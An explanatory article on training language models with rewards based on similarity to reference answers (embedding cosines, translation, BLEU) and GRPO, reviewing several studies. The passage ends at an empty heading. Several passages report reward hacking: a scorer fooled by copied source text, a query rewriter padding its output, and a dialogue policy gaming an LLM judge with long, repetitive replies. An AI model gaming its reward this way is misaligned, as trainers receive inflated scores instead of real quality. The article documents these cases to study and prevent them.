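# Reference-anchored rewards: training language models by embedding similarity and translation instead of preference labels

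## How comparison with a reference answer becomes a reward

A reference-anchored reward is a training signal for language models that scores a model's answer by how close it is in meaning to a text that somebody has already accepted as a good answer to the same prompt. Usually a separate neural network turns both texts into lists of numbers and a formula measures how close the lists are. Sometimes the method also uses a translation system. It is more common to learn the score from human or AI judgements about which of two answers is better. Because a reference-anchored reward compares meanings rather than words, an answer in Swahili can count as close to a reference in English.

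### The usual route: preference labels and a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. After its initial training on web text, it continues a prompt instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, includes an example in which a large untuned model is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model outputs George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about a treaty on plant varieties. After further training, a model answers the prompt and then stops.

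Part of that further training is reinforcement learning, which treats the model as a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output y for each prompt x. A reward r(x, y) is a number assigned to a finished output. Training makes high-reward outputs more probable.

For a sum, a program can check the answer and supply the reward. No program can check advice on sleeping better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this in three steps, as Lambert sets them out: train a model that can follow questions, collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the policy against the reward model's scores. A preference label records that a person, or another language model, found one of two answers to the same prompt better. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry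 formula links its scores to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices the annotators made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

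Once trained on preference labels, a reward model can score answers to prompts that no annotator saw. But someone has to produce the labels, and in *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe good preference data as scarce or unavailable for low-resource languages (those with little text or annotated data).

### Similarity in place of preference

The alternative fits on one line:

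r(x, y) = similarity(y, y*)

Here y* is the reference answer. The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side and matters only through the choice of y*. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) uses perhaps the simplest version, the cosine similarity between embeddings of the model's response and of a human-written one. It changes only the definition of the reward in the RLHF objective.

They also state the underlying assumption that responses closer in meaning to the reference are better. This assumption is stronger for some prompts than for others. If a user wants a name for a cat, the reference is one of thousands of good answers. If a user wants to know how to reset a particular router, most good answers resemble each other, so distance from the reference is at least some evidence of a mistake. A practical drawback is that every training prompt needs its own reference, whereas a reward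 model needs none once it has been trained.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is the list of numbers that an encoder, itself a neural network, assigns to a text. Real lists are long, often around a thousand numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The cosine similarity of embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Suppose the reference has the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5. An output at (4, 3) also has length 5, and the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. An output at (4, −3) has a dot product of 12 − 12 = 0 and a cosine of 0. An output at (6, 8) scores exactly 1, because it points the same way as the reference and the cosine ignores length.

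The formula only compares vectors, so whether a high cosine indicates similar content depends entirely on how the encoder learned to place texts. The main way to train an encoder for comparison across languages is contrastive learning on pairs of sentences and their translations. In *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020) used this method to build LaBSE, an encoder for at least 109 languages, from 6 billion such pairs.

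The training takes a batch of N pairs at a time. For each source sentence, the encoder computes a similarity score s₁ with the true translation and scores s₂ to s_N with the other sentences in the batch, which serve as wrong answers at no extra cost. The loss for that sentence is

−log [ exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)) ]

If the batch holds three pairs and the scores are 8 for the true translation and 5 and 2 for the others, the fraction is 0.95 and the loss is about 0.05. If the true translation had scored 5 and a wrong sentence 8, the fraction would be under 0.05 and the loss about 3. Reducing the loss therefore moves translations closer together and other sentences further apart. Feng and colleagues used batches of 4,096 and also subtracted a fixed margin from the true pair's score during training. The margin forces a wider gap between a translation and its near neighbours,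 and it helped a good deal.

In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with several encoders. For each non-English sentence, they retrieved the English candidate whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity, and counted an error if it was not the translation. In a harder version, they added English distractors that differ only slightly from the correct translation. The results below compare their encoder, OmniSONAR, with its predecessor SONAR, LaBSE, and a small general-purpose encoder from the Qwen family.

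| Encoder | Error, 80 widely covered languages | Error, about 200 languages | Error, about 200 languages with near-miss distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSONAR | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| SONAR | 0.2% | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| LaBSE | 1.1% | 10.2% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 13.3% | 27.0% | 71.1% |

An encoder that accepts text in many languages does not necessarily align those languages, as the Qwen row shows. Janeiro and colleagues therefore distinguish multilingual encoders, which treat alignment as one task among several, from cross-lingual encoders, which prioritize it. The last column is probably the most relevant to a reward, because a reward has to distinguish the right answer from one that is on topic but has a wrong number or a missing "not". Picking out a translation is easier than grading an answer, so low error here is necessary for a good reward but does not guarantee one.

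### Two routes across languages

A Swahili answer can be compared with an English reference in two ways. The first embeds both texts with the same cross-lingual encoder and computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings. The second, translate-then-compare, translates the answer into English before comparing it with the reference, which allows any English-language measure, including plain word overlap. A variant scores how well the output translates into the reference. The first method is limited by how well the encoder represents Swahili. In the second, the translation system can garble a good answer or improve a clumsy one before the comparison.

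The shared space is designed to ignore differences of language, so an answer in the wrong language can score as well as one in the right language. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Tibetan and addressed this problem with a rule that checks the script of the output and withholds part of the reward when languages mix.

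### From rewards to updates: GRPO

A reward says how good an output is (or how close to the reference). Something still has to turn that number into a change in the policy. Most of the recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor, PPO, needed a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares outputs with each other:

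1. The current policy writes a group of G outputs for one prompt.
2. The reward function scores each output.
3. Each score becomes an advantage, its distance from the group's mean in standard deviations: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. An update raises the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in outputs with a negative one.
5. A penalty holds the policy near the starting model, a frozen copy from before the training run.

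Suppose four outputs have cosines of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 with the reference. Their mean is 0.75, so the deviations are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. The squared deviations average 0.0125, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.112. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then makes the first two outputs less likely and the last two more likely. This calculation divides the sum of squares by four, but some software divides by three, which shrinks the outer advantages to ±1.16. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) lists this convention among the things that affect how the estimate behaves.

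The normalisation matters particularly for similarity rewards. Cosines of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 would give exactly the same advantages, so it does no harm if an encoder's scores all run high or all run low. But 0.810, 0.811, 0.812 and 0.813 would also give the same advantages, so when the outputs are nearly tied, GRPO magnifies tiny differences that may be noise. If all four scores are identical, the model learns nothing from them, and implementations set a minimum for the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

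All tokens in an output share one advantage, so training makes an excellent sentence in a poor answer less likely along with the rest. To keep each update small, GRPO tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy sampled it. With the setting that Liu and colleagues use, the objective stops rewarding increases for a token in a good output once the ratio reaches 1.2, and stops rewarding decreases for a token in a bad output once it falls to 0.8. This clipping removes the incentive for further change, as Rane and colleagues point out, but puts no hard limit on how far the policy drifts over many updates.

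The penalty in step 5 does this. It multiplies a coefficient β by an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. For each token, let u be its probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the policy. The estimate is u − log u − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.19 when the policy has doubled the token's probability. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 and 64 outputs per question. Liu and colleagues use 0.01 with 8 outputs, and Wang and colleagues use 0.001 with 8, which makes the penalty much weaker.

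### How this differs from imitating the reference

Anyone who has reference answers could simply train the model to reproduce them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this by minimising

−Σ log π(y*ᵢ | x, y*₁ … y*ᵢ₋₁)

In supervised fine-tuning, the model is given the prompt and the reference's earlier tokens at each position, and training raises the probability of the reference's next token. With a similarity reward, the model instead generates its own answer, and the reference is used only to score that answer.

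Suppose the reference reads "Take the tablet with food" and the policy tends to write "Swallow the pill during a meal". SFT raises the probability of "Take" and, because next-token probabilities sum to one, lowers that of alternatives such as "Swallow". A good encoder gives the two sentences similar embeddings, so the cosine reward doesn't push the policy to change its wording. Zhang and colleagues' main argument for the method is that it treats paraphrases as equally valid. The risk is that a sentence with the opposite meaning, such as "Take the tablet without food", may lose little reward, depending on the encoder, because it shares nearly every word with the reference.

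Training on the policy's own outputs may also do less damage to what the model already knows. Lambert describes a street-navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models were trained on compass directions and then tested on "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning only adjusts text the policy was already fairly likely to produce, while SFT trains it on outside text that may be far from anything it would write. However, navigation steps are either right or wrong, so the result supports learning from the policy's own outputs but doesn't show that similarity works as a score.

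SFT takes less compute than GRPO because it doesn't require sampling and scoring eight outputs per prompt. It can also teach a model things it would never write unprompted. GRPO can't do this, because when every output in a group is gibberish, it has nothing good to reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore began with a short round of SFT on 5,000 examples to get the model writing passable Tibetan before reinforcement learning.

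### When the score and the quality part ways

A similarity score, like a reward model's score, is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality people want. Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve its purpose. Liu and colleagues give an example from translation, where a model that scores translations against their source text assigned a perfect score to an output that just repeated the source. Over-optimisation means training on a proxy past the point where true quality begins to fall.

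Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised policy can earn high rewards even on new prompts, because it has become better at the proxy. Measuring cosine similarity on held-out prompts will therefore not reveal over-optimisation. Detecting it requires a different measure, such as human readers' judgements.

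## Embedding similarity in instruction following and Thai legal answers

The simplest way to test a similarity reward is to take data normally used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and use it for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues did this with RLSR, short for "reinforcement learning with supervised reward". SFT and RLSR get the same prompts and reference answers, so neither has an advantage in data.

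The RLSR experiments used three base models with no instruction training: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B (8B means 8 billion parameters). Each model was trained separately on 100,000 examples sampled from each of two instruction datasets, TULU and INFINITY, in three ways: SFT, RLSR, and SFT followed by RLSR. During RLSR, the model generated eight answers per prompt, each up to 4,096 tokens long, and the reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each answer and the reference answer.

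They ran everything with two encoders. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has about 23 million parameters (the paper gives 33 million) and processed only the first 512 tokens of a text, roughly 400 words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B has 8 billion parameters and a limit of 32,000 tokens, enough for any answer in the experiment.

The paper is inconsistent about what goes into the encoder. Its introduction defines the reward using embeddings of the prompt and answer together, while the formula in its method section embeds only the answer. Including the prompt might make the embedding more informative, since an answer like "Yes, but only on weekdays" means little without its question. But the same prompt would accompany both the generated answer and the reference, which would raise every cosine similarity and narrow the gaps between answers, and a long prompt would use up much of the small encoder's 512 tokens. The experiments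 probably used the method section's formula, since the text around it also describes embeddings of responses.

### Text past the cut-off

The small encoder receives only the first 512 tokens of an answer, so the answer can end in nonsense without lowering its cosine similarity to the reference. In an answer of the maximum length, seven eighths of the text would have no effect on the score. The reference is cut at 512 tokens too, so when it is long, the policy learns to match only its opening.

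GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when an answer starts well, it also reinforces the text after token 512, whether that text is good or bad. Only a weak KL penalty keeps that later text close to what the starting model would write.

The real cut-off may have come even earlier. In *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json*, a discussion on the encoder's download page, Aarsen explains that the standard software deliberately cuts texts at 256 tokens because the encoder was trained on texts of about that length. He tried both limits on a document-search benchmark, and the score was slightly worse with 512 tokens (0.461) than with 256 (0.472). In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, another user, luciancap001, pointed out that the encoder's files give different limits. So Wang and colleagues either used the encoder on longer texts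 than it was built for, or had their texts cut at half the length they thought.

The policies show no obvious sign of having exploited the loophole. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, answers from models trained by RLSR alone with the small encoder averaged between 933 and 1,857 characters, or 230 to 460 tokens at about four characters per token. A typical answer would therefore fit within 512 tokens, though often not within 256.

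Wang and colleagues also applied one rule to the whole answer. An answer receives a penalty of −1 if its longest repeated passage is longer than both 100 characters and a tenth of the reference. With a 2,000-character reference, for example, the passage must exceed 200 characters to trigger the penalty. Answers on the right topic normally have positive cosines, so a penalised answer will usually rank at the bottom of its group.

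Base models are prone to this kind of looping. Before training, Llama's AlpacaEval answers averaged 26,514 characters, about ten pages. A cosine reward alone may not discourage looping much, since repetition doesn't change what a text is about. Wang and colleagues found that training was stable without the rule but kept it as a precaution. The rule would catch an ending that loops after token 512, but not one that rambles without repeating itself.

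Length problems are easy to miss if a team monitors only the reward. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun et al., 2026) describes a model that rewrites users' search queries at TikTok. Its reward comes from the search engine's relevance model and involves no reference answer, but the failure is similar. The model learned to produce wordier rewrites because they scored higher, and measures based on the reward would have counted this as continued improvement. The team caught the problem with separate checks, including output length and how often the model stopped by itself. They then added penalties for exceeding a target length and for reaching the length cap, neither of which RLSR has.

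### What RLSR gained and lost

AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if length made no difference. Arena-Hard, which also uses an LLM judge, has harder prompts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on INFINITY:

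| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Arena-Hard, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.98% | 9.70% | 7,021 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| SFT | 21.01% | 19.56% | 2,164 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| RLSR, small encoder | 26.34% | 22.57% | 1,785 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| RLSR, large encoder | 30.36% | 34.96% | 2,269 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| SFT then RLSR, small encoder | 30.73% | 22.64% | 1,576 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
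| SFT then RLSR, large encoder | 31.85% | 27.56% | 1,797 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The paper's abstract highlights length-controlled win rates of 21.01% for SFT, 26.34% for RLSR, and 30.73% for SFT followed by RLSR. RLSR beats SFT here on both the raw and length-controlled measures, but the benefit of adding SFT first is less clear. With the small encoder, it barely changes the raw win rate (22.57% against 22.64%), so the whole improvement comes from the correction for shorter answers. That correction is reasonable, but it is a statistical estimate. With the TULU data, RLSR with the small encoder roughly doubles SFT's length-controlled rate on the same model, from 8.28% to 16.43%, while the raw rate rises from 6.74% to 8.14%. Both raw rates are below the 9.70% of the untrained model, which gave very long answers.

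With the small encoder, RLSR beats SFT on the length-controlled measure in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. It loses on INFINITY with Llama (11.17% against 14.92%) and narrowly with Qwen-32B. With the large encoder, it beats SFT in the Qwen-32B case but still loses in the Llama one. On Arena-Hard, RLSR beats SFT in every combination, with both encoders and on both measures. But the Arena-Hard scores are very low. The highest for RLSR alone is 6.9, many of the gaps are under one point, and the paper gives no margins of error.

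Wang and colleagues also ran 18 standard benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and bias. RLSR with the small encoder beat SFT on 9 to 16 of them, depending on the model and data, often because SFT had made the model worse. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama scored 65.4 before training, 57.0 after SFT on TULU and 65.0 after RLSR. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SFT on TULU lowered Qwen-7B's score from 81.5 to 73.5, while RLSR raised it to 83.2. Wang and colleagues used the same SFT learning rate for all three models, at least ten times the rate for RLSR, so a lower SFT rate might have done less damage.

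However, RLSR sometimes taught the model very little. On HumanEval, which checks short programs by running them, Qwen-7B scored 56.71 both before training and after RLSR on TULU with the small encoder. SFT raised the score to 65.24, and RLSR with the large encoder raised it to 62.80.

The largest loss is on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. SFT on TULU raised Llama's score from 18.0 to 58.4. Using RLSR instead raised it only to 20.6 with the small encoder and lowered it to 13.7 with the large one. This is a bad result for a method meant to improve instruction following. A likely reason is that an answer with four bullet points has nearly the same embedding as one with three, so the cosine reward hardly penalizes a wrong count. The Qwen models did much better, perhaps because they already followed such instructions more often before this training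 (42.0 for Qwen-7B), so GRPO had more correct answers to reinforce. Adding RLSR after SFT on TULU raised IFEval scores for all three models, to as much as 81.5 for Qwen-32B, so RLSR looks more useful as a second stage than as a replacement for SFT.

### Thai legal answers

Legal questions should suit a similarity reward better than open-ended requests, because good answers to the same legal question must agree in substance. *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards* (Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions about Thai financial law. The model receives a question and up to ten sections of law, some of them irrelevant, then writes its reasoning, an answer and a list of the sections it relies on.

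The similarity reward is only one part of the total:

- 1 point for following the required format. Without it, the total is zero.
- 0.5 points for citing sections that were in the prompt. Citing any other section makes the total zero.
- Up to 1 point for citation F1, which combines the share of cited sections that are correct with the share of correct sections that the model cited.
- Up to 1 point for similarity between the answer and the reference answer.

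The similarity comes from BGE-M3, a multilingual encoder, although here both texts are in Thai. It is a "multi-head" score rather than a plain cosine, according to the team's preprint, *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025). BGE-M3 can compare two texts by their whole-text embeddings, by weighted matches between words, and by matching each token's embedding to the closest one in the other text. When the team used the encoder to search for relevant laws, they weighted these three methods 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. So the reward probably includes some direct credit for using the same words as the reference.

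For comparison, they replaced the similarity score with an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much of the reference's content the answer covers, and another point if the answer does not contradict the reference. The encoder and the judge compare the two texts differently, but both need a reference answer and neither needs preference labels.

They trained three 7-billion-parameter models, a general Qwen model and two versions of it with extra Thai training, called Typhoon2 and OpenThaiGPT. The first test set has questions much like the training data. The second consists of real rulings by the Thai tax authority. GPT-4o graded coverage and consistency (the absence of contradictions). The table averages the results for the three models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

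| Training | Financial law: citation F1 | Coverage | Consistency | Tax rulings: citation F1 | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| SFT | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| GRPO, LLM judge | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GRPO, similarity | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

On the familiar questions, both versions of GRPO clearly beat SFT. Typhoon2's combined score rose from 0.684 with SFT to 0.777 with GRPO, an increase of about 14%. The abstract overstates this margin by reporting a 31% increase "over instruction tuning". In the results table, 31% is Typhoon2's improvement over the model before any of this training.

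Most of the improvement in citations comes from rewarding citations directly. When the team trained OpenThaiGPT with no reward for the answer itself, citation F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.67, but coverage fell from 0.56 to 0.55. Adding the similarity reward raised citation F1 to 0.70 and coverage to 0.72. This increase in coverage is the best evidence in the study that rewarding similarity to a reference can improve answers.

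However, good citations don't guarantee good answers. The Qwen model trained with similarity matched GPT-4o's citation F1 of 0.71, but its coverage was 0.72 against GPT-4o's 0.85.

### Where similarity stopped working

On the tax rulings, similarity training improved citations on average but did not improve the answers. Coverage fell from 0.34 to 0.25 for OpenThaiGPT, and consistency fell from 0.55 to 0.49 for Typhoon2. The standard deviation over three runs of the same model was often 0.02 to 0.05, so small differences between methods on this test set are weak evidence that one method is better.

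In a separate check, Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared BGE-M3 similarity with coverage and consistency grades for individual answers. Higher similarity went with better grades on the financial-law questions, but there was no such relationship on the tax rulings.

Differences between the two sets help to explain this. The average reference answer is about 75 characters long for financial law and 606 for tax. A financial-law question typically depends on one section of law, while a tax ruling depends on 2.6 on average. An answer that resembles a single short reference sentence probably gets the main point right, but when the reference is a long chain of reasoning, an answer can share most of its vocabulary and still get a crucial step wrong.

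In one example, a state agency signs a research funding agreement and asks whether it is exempt from stamp duty. It is not, because the agreement legally counts as a contract for work, which is taxable, and the agency's commercial activities disqualify it from the exemption. The model trained with similarity skipped classifying the contract and answered that the agency was exempt. The model trained with the LLM judge got both steps right. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that similarity rewards closeness to the final answer and gives too little weight to the steps before it. That is plausible, but one example can't establish it, and in another of their cases both models failed.

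### Is an encoder a good substitute for an LLM judge?

Training with BGE-M3 took 104 GPU-hours and cost about $85 at the rental prices the team used, compared with 264 GPU-hours and $216 with the judge. The paper's claim of a 2.5-fold saving is based on these figures. Much of the saving comes from not needing a second GPU to host the judge. The difference in elapsed time was smaller, with training taking four days and eight hours instead of five and a half days.

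On the financial-law questions, the embedding-similarity reward also produced higher coverage for all three models, which is surprising because the judge was rewarding almost exactly what GPT-4o later graded. The judge was also nearly as accurate as GPT-4o on a sample of financial-law answers, with an F1 score of 0.84 on coverage and 0.97 on consistency, compared with GPT-4o's 0.88 and 0.98. The similarity reward may have done better because the judge can give only three coverage scores. If all ten answers in a group are partly right, they all get 0.5 and GRPO gets no training signal from their coverage, while a similarity score still ranks them.

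But the judge produced higher consistency for all three models. Similarity training made the general Qwen model's answers cover more of the reference but contradict it slightly more often, lowering consistency from 0.84 to 0.82. The combined score weights coverage and consistency equally, which is hard to justify for legal advice because telling a client something false is usually worse than leaving something out.

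When the team added the two rewards together for OpenThaiGPT, coverage was 0.61, lower than with the judge alone (0.67) or similarity alone (0.72). They didn't try different weights, so this only rules out an unweighted sum.

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, made a similar comparison with explanations for Italian medical-school entrance questions. They found that cosines between explanations were high across the board, so they adjusted the score:

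r = 4 × [cos(output, reference) − cos(output, average)]

Here "average" is the mean embedding of a random set of texts from the data. An output with a cosine of 0.90 to the reference and 0.70 to the average scores 0.8. A more generic output, with cosines of 0.85 and 0.75, scores 0.4. The correction subtracts more from outputs that resemble explanations in general, so it affects training under GRPO, whereas subtracting a fixed number from every score would not.

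They then had three LLMs choose between pairs of explanations and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The model trained with similarity scored 1554, against 1507 for a word-overlap reward, 1481 for an LLM judge and 1467 for the starting model. On the usual Elo scale, the similarity-trained model would win about 60% of comparisons with the judge-trained one. The two models answered the questions with nearly the same accuracy (0.581 with similarity and 0.580 with the judge), so the advantage was in the explanations. No humans compared the explanations, and LLMs also did the grading in the Thai study.

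LLM judges can be gamed too. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes training against a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The policy learned to write very long replies, ask unnecessary questions, repeat recent turns word for word and put several alternative replies in brackets. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, and a reward based on length led to new ones. All these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but its cost and rate limits made it impractical for training.

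## Word overlap with a reference as a rival to reward models

The encoders used for RLSR and the Thai legal models had learned from large amounts of text which sentences have similar meanings. But if most of the useful signal is in the reference answer, a much cruder comparison should work nearly as well. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BLEUBERI* using BLEU, a formula that counts the words and phrases a response shares with the reference and ignores meaning.

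### How BLEU works

Translation researchers have used BLEU since 2002 to compare machine translations with human ones. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. With equal weights, the score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for short outputs. Suppose the reference is "Take the tablet with food every morning" and the output is "Take the tablet with water every morning". Six of the output's seven words match, along with four of its six pairs, two of its five triples and one of its four runs of four. Multiplying 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4 gives about 0.057, and the fourth root of that is 0.49.

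Precision doesn't measure what an output leaves out, so the fragment "Take the tablet with" has perfect precision for every n. The brevity penalty (BP) corrects for this. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is larger than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The fragment has four words and the reference has seven, so the fragment's score falls from 1 to 0.47. Repeating an n-gram doesn't raise the score either, because BLEU credits it only as many times as it occurs in the reference. If there are several references, BLEU uses the highest count in any one of them.

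The obvious weakness of word overlap is that it penalizes paraphrase. "Swallow your pill at breakfast each day" is good advice by the standard of this reference, but it shares no words with it, so it scores zero (or close to zero, with the smoothing that Chang and colleagues used). The answer with the wrong advice about water scores 0.49.

### How often BLEU agrees with people

Chatbot Arena is a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Chang and colleagues took 889 of these votes, leaving out ties, and checked how often the winning answer also had the higher BLEU score. The data has no reference answers, so they had various language models write them.

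| Method of choosing between two answers | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which would put it below the smaller one.)

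Always choosing the longer answer already gets 65.1%, so it is fairest to compare how much each method adds to that. BLEU with five references adds about 9 points, even though it can't recognise synonyms, and the best reward model adds about 12. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score worked better than either alone, so the two probably make different mistakes.

It is less clear that five references are much better than one. The sets began with Gemini and DeepSeek, and Claude was added only as the fourth reference. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adding a better reference, since a single reference from Claude gives most of the improvement that five references give.

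Gemini is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were used to judge, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. This is a problem, probably because of BLEU's brevity penalty. When an answer is as short relative to the reference as it was with Gemini's, making it 10% longer raises the penalty's multiplier by about half, so BLEU mostly favors the longer answer.

On a larger set of 18,219 votes, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct answers can look quite different. The software also splits text into words in a way that suits languages written with spaces. Zhang and colleagues, who trained the Tibetan model, found that adding BLEU to their reward made the results worse.

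Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *HREF*. They used references written by people and balanced the lengths of the answers, so that choosing the longer one agreed with annotators only 43.1% of the time. ROUGE, a relative of BLEU that puts more weight on how much of the reference the output covers, agreed with annotators 60.3% of the time, and embedding similarity 62.5%. Random choice agreed with them 48.2% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other only 67.0% of the time. Word overlap therefore predicts annotators' preferences better than chance even when choosing the longer answer does not.

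How well word overlap works depends on the task. For questions whose answer is in a supplied passage, ROUGE agreed with people 70.3% of the time, close to the human figure of 71.9%. For brainstorming, its agreement fell to 52.4%, and embeddings did no better than chance. Lyu and colleagues also found that embedding similarity agreed with people more often when a model had written the reference. If the same is true of BLEU, the Chatbot Arena figures may somewhat overstate its agreement with people.

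### Training on BLEU

For training, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, many of them writing tasks, from the TULU data. Each prompt came with a reference answer. People wrote 45% of the reference answers, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The base model answered every prompt, and the team kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores.

This selection matters a lot. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 across the benchmarks after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest. Its average before training was 34.3, so training on the easiest prompts made it slightly worse, although the paper describes an improvement in every case. Perhaps the model's answers to those prompts were already about as close to the reference as they would get, and GRPO was reinforcing chance differences in wording.

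GRPO then sampled eight answers per prompt, each up to 512 tokens, with BLEU as the reward. In a parallel run the 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers instead. Llama-3.1-8B could barely follow instructions, so it first had a round of SFT on the whole pool. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on four benchmarks: MT-Bench (80 conversations), two versions of Arena-Hard, and WildBench (1,024 queries from real users). These are the averages:

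| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, the first SFT only) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU comes close to the reward model on Qwen-7B, trails it by 2.4 points on Qwen-3B and is slightly ahead of it on Llama. A random reward did not meaningfully improve the Qwen models, so the gains come from BLEU.

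BLEU compares less favorably with SFT. One pass through the data takes about 156 updates for SFT and 1,250 for GRPO. When SFT also gets 1,250 updates, it beats GRPO with BLEU on both Qwen models and ties with it on Llama. Since training directly on the references can also rival a reward model here, the results are good evidence that the references are valuable but rather weak evidence for BLEU.

Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The second co-author preferred the answer from the model trained with a reward model in the other 47.5%. If that co-author rated more than 5% of pairs as ties, the BLEU-trained model lost more often than it won.

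The BLEU-trained model did better on factual accuracy. An automatic checker that looks up each claim on the web gave it 54.2 on history questions, compared with 50.5 for the policy trained with the reward model and 51.4 for one-pass SFT. But the checker judges each claim separately, so an answer can score well even if it gets the question wrong. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named someone who had died, according to the checker. The checker rejected only 3 of the answer's 19 claims, because many of the others were safe remarks about the world wars and technological change.

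### Changing the reference and changing the measure

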